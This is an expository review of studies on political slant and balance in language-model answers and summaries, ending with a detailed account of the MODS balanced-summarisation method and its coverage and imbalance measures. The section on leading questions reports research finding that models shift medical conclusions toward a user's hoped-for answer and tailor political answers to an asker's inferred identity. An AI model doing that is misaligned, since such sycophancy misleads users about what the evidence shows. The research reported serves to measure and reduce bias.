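A model may write a strong case for one side and a weak one for the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test for this. According to eWeek's article *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, and language models grade the responses. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven.

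Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own and its competitors' models, all of which now have successors. The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with GPT-5 as graders and suggests that Claude put more weight on whether the two responses had similar depth, evidence and structure. This standard is stricter and more useful to a debater who may have to argue either side.

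*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models' responses for and against 14 topics, and rated how much each response hedged on a scale from 1 to 5. Every model hedged more on the con side, by 0.43 points on average, and the gap ran in the same direction in every language tested. These results are compatible with high scores for even-handedness, since a model can write equally full answers for both sides and still qualify one of them more.

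Which side counts as "con" depends on how the topic is worded. People who are on the con side of "banning homeschooling" are on the pro side of "allowing homeschooling". Testing each topic in both forms would help show whether models hedge more when they argue against any proposal or when they defend particular political positions.

Both tests concern political responses in general rather than summaries of a supplied text. A summary should hedge each side's claims as much as the source does, even if one side's claims end up more hedged than the other's.

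### Slant in ordinary summaries

Users who ask for a plain summary may also get one that leans to one side, though the largest test found that summaries usually reduce slant. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the summarising tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. A language model labelled the political slant of each article and summary.

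On average, the summary was less slanted than the article for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral summary. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two sides.

All three browsers treated articles about the Republican Party unevenly. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other two and excludes neutral articles with slanted summaries.

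| Article's stance | Articles | More neutral summary | Summaries still taking a stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 490 |
| Against Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 3,250 |
| For Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 490 |
| Against Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 1,420 |

Unfavourable articles about Republicans outnumbered favourable ones by 5.0 to 1, and the ratio rose to about 6.6 to 1 among the summaries that still took a stance. For Democrats it barely changed, from 2.8 to 2.9. The summaries contained less partisan material overall, but the remaining material was more lopsided. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how articles express their stances rather than a bias in the tools.

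A summary that tones down an article's argument is unhelpful to a debater. An article that strongly supports a claim may look like weak evidence in a neutral summary, and the debater may never open it.

Results are less favourable when models summarise several articles at once. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) grouped news articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had 13 open-weight models summarise each group. One of their five fairness measures is the gap between the largest and smallest shares of a summary's sentences labelled left, centre and right. For example, a summary with five left, four right and one centrist sentence has a gap of 40 percentage points. Another measure compares the summary's political mix with that of the articles, so a summary that reproduces an uneven mix can still score well.

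The models consistently gave centrist material too little space and partisan material too much. Medium-sized models were generally fairer than the largest in the same family. Prompting for fairness helped some models but not others. No method corrected the differences between how positively the summaries and the articles described people and organisations.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the browser study. Combining articles forces a model to choose between sources, whereas a summary of one article can only keep or soften its slant. The political labels are also rough, because Huang and colleagues gave each article its publisher's rating, and a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral report.

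### Questions that reveal the user's view

The wording of a question can also influence the conclusion a model draws from evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller systems, the abstracts of clinical trials with questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another language model judged whether each answer reported a higher, lower, unchanged or uncertain outcome with the treatment. Both questions were asked about the same trials, so the answers should have reached the same conclusion.

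To allow for random variation, Yun and colleagues also asked the positive version twice.

| Type of conversation | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, opposite wordings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| All | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

The effect was larger in the four-turn conversations, where the user went on to mention a friend's experience and online testimonials, and then announced a decision. Using plain language instead of medical terms made no significant difference. However, nearly a quarter of the answers disagreed even when the question was identical, so a user would need several answers to each wording to tell whether the wording mattered.

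A user's stated politics can have a similar effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models adapted their political answers to the asker's stated identity. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican (a correlation of 0.80, though across only six models). The study concludes that the models adapt their answers to the inferred asker, and that they treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants an answer typical of Democrats. It did not test summaries, but the same behaviour could bias a summary for a user who has mentioned their politics and wants a neutral account.

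A debater who asks for support wants a summary that argues for the claim. But the medical questions were about what the evidence showed, so an answer that follows the user's hopes is an error. A prompt should therefore specify whether the user wants support for a claim or an account of the evidence, because a leading question could mean either.

### MODS: a summary that favours no side

In *MODS*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues aim instead to summarise both sides. They define a debatable question as a yes/no question to which a set of documents gives opposing, equally valid answers. Each paragraph of the summary covers one topic, and both the individual paragraphs and the summary as a whole must draw on every document and favour neither answer.

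Putting all the documents into one prompt often fails. When asked about the expansion of the European Union, GPT-4 cited only three of six documents and mostly gave arguments in favour. Language models tend to miss text in the middle of a long prompt, and may leave out documents that contradict their training data.

MODS, short for "mixture of document speakers", borrows the format of a panel discussion. Each "speaker" is a separate call to GPT-4 that reads passages from only one document. The system works in five steps:

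1. A search program retrieves the three passages in each document most relevant to the question. GPT-4 reads these extracts and plans the topics. For "Is law school worth it?", the topics might be cost and jobs.
2. For each topic, the program retrieves a new set of extracts. A "moderator", also GPT-4, picks the documents that bear on the topic and writes a separate query for each. On jobs, it might query one document about market trends and another about graduates of elite universities.
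3. The program uses each query to retrieve three passages from its document. The speaker lists the facts in them that support "yes" and those that support "no".
4. The program adds the facts to an outline under the topic, with the document's number, the query and the side.
5. GPT-4 turns the outline into a summary with citations, either in one go or topic by topic.

The tailored queries help because documents cover a topic in different ways, and one general query may miss the most useful passages in some of them. The outline then separates the two sides before the final call, so the model doesn't have to do this while writing.

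### Measuring coverage and balance

Balepur and colleagues tested MODS on two collections. ConflictingQA provided 290 document sets for controversial questions that people might type into a search engine, such as whether fires benefit forests. They built the 183 sets in DebateQFS from archived copies of Debatepedia, collecting the web pages that each debate cited as supporting or refuting references. They discarded sets with fewer than five sources and sets in which the smaller side had less than a quarter of the sources.

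Every document in both collections has a "yes" or "no" label, so the citations in a summary can serve as a measure of balance. Coverage is the share of documents that the summary cites. If p is the share of the cited documents labelled "yes", the imbalance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split:

$$I = p \ln \frac{p}{0.5} + (1 - p) \ln \frac{1 - p}{0.5}$$

For a summary that cites six documents, the possible values are:

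| Documents cited on each side | Imbalance |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.24 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.69 |

A third measure compares the proportions among the citations with those in the document set, rather than with an even split. Balepur and colleagues call it faithfulness, though it doesn't measure whether the statements are true to their sources. Using a language model to check that separately, they found that about 98% of MODS's citations supported the sentences they were attached to.

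The table gives results on DebateQFS for summaries with three topics. All the systems used the same version of GPT-4, from 2023.

| System | Coverage | Imbalance | Coverage per paragraph | Imbalance per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 0.21 | 28% | 0.43 |
| Draft updated one document at a time | 62% | 0.24 | 47% | 0.31 |
| Each document summarised, then merged | 79% | 0.09 | 36% | 0.30 |
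| MODS, written topic by topic | 87% | 0.07 | 61% | 0.13 |

MODS's advantage in balance is greatest within paragraphs. Over whole summaries, merging separate summaries was nearly as balanced as MODS on DebateQFS and slightly more balanced on ConflictingQA, with an imbalance of 0.096 against 0.100. Some of the difference within paragraphs comes from document coverage, because a paragraph that cites only one document always has the maximum imbalance of 0.69.

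Giving each document its own speaker was the most important part of the design. When a single GPT-4 call handled all the extracts for a topic, the share of documents represented under that topic in the DebateQFS outlines fell from 78% to 46%, and the number of facts fell by more than half. In another test, leaving the "yes" and "no" labels out of the outline raised the summaries' imbalance from 0.02 to 0.08.

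Readers also found the MODS summaries more balanced. On DebateQFS, 76 people rated the balance of whole summaries at 4.03 out of 5 for MODS and 3.55 for the single prompt. For individual paragraphs, the ratings were 3.84 and 2.78. Whole summaries were about equally readable, but people rated the single prompt's paragraphs slightly easier to read (4.44 against 4.21).

These ratings partly make up for a weakness in the citation measures, which count a document's label but ignore what the summary takes from it. A summary could cite a "no" document only for its concession to the "yes" side and still count as balanced. Newer models may use long prompts better than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which would narrow MODS's lead.

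### One set of documents, two summaries

Balepur and colleagues print part of an outline for the question "Are EVs beneficial for individuals and governments?", which is useful for comparing the two aims. The first three columns below paraphrase some of the outline's facts, and the last two show what a good system for each aim would probably keep. The one-sided summary supports the claim that electric cars are beneficial.

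| Document | Fact | Label in the outline | Balanced summary | One-sided summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parked electric cars can store energy for the power grid | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | One model costs less than $25,000 | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Electric cars cut carbon dioxide emissions by 17% to 22% | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | The Bush administration supported removing quotas for electric cars | No | Keep, for coverage | Omit |
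| 6 | Buyers pay $5,000 extra to save half a ton of carbon a year | No | Keep | Omit, unless the summary calls the cars affordable |
| 7 | General Motors chose lead-acid batteries because they were durable and reliable | Yes | Optional | Omit |
| 7 | Lead batteries store 0.4% as much energy per kilogram as petrol | No | Keep | Omit |

The fact about quotas is weak evidence that electric cars are a bad idea, but it is the only one listed here from document 5, so a system that has to represent every document has a reason to include it. A one-sided system should instead drop weak material, even when it has the right label. For example, the choice of lead-acid batteries is labelled "yes", but it has little bearing on whether electric cars benefit anyone.

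The one-sided summary would cite documents 1, 2 and 3. If all three have a "yes" label, its coverage is 43% of the seven documents and its imbalance is 0.69, the worst possible. MODS's measures would therefore rank it near the bottom even though it does what the user asked. A fairer measure of coverage would count only the sound supporting points, and the summary contains all three.

The outline could still be a good starting point for one-sided summaries, since a program could keep the facts on one side and discard the rest. Balepur and colleagues suggest that future systems might take the user's view into account and either support or challenge it. But the labels in their outlines agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. A balanced summary still includes a mislabelled fact, though it may appear as support for the wrong answer, while a one-sided summary either leaves out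 useful evidence or presents an objection as support. If the error rate is the same among the selected facts, about two in ten would be on the wrong side, so the program would need to check each fact against the claim before writing.
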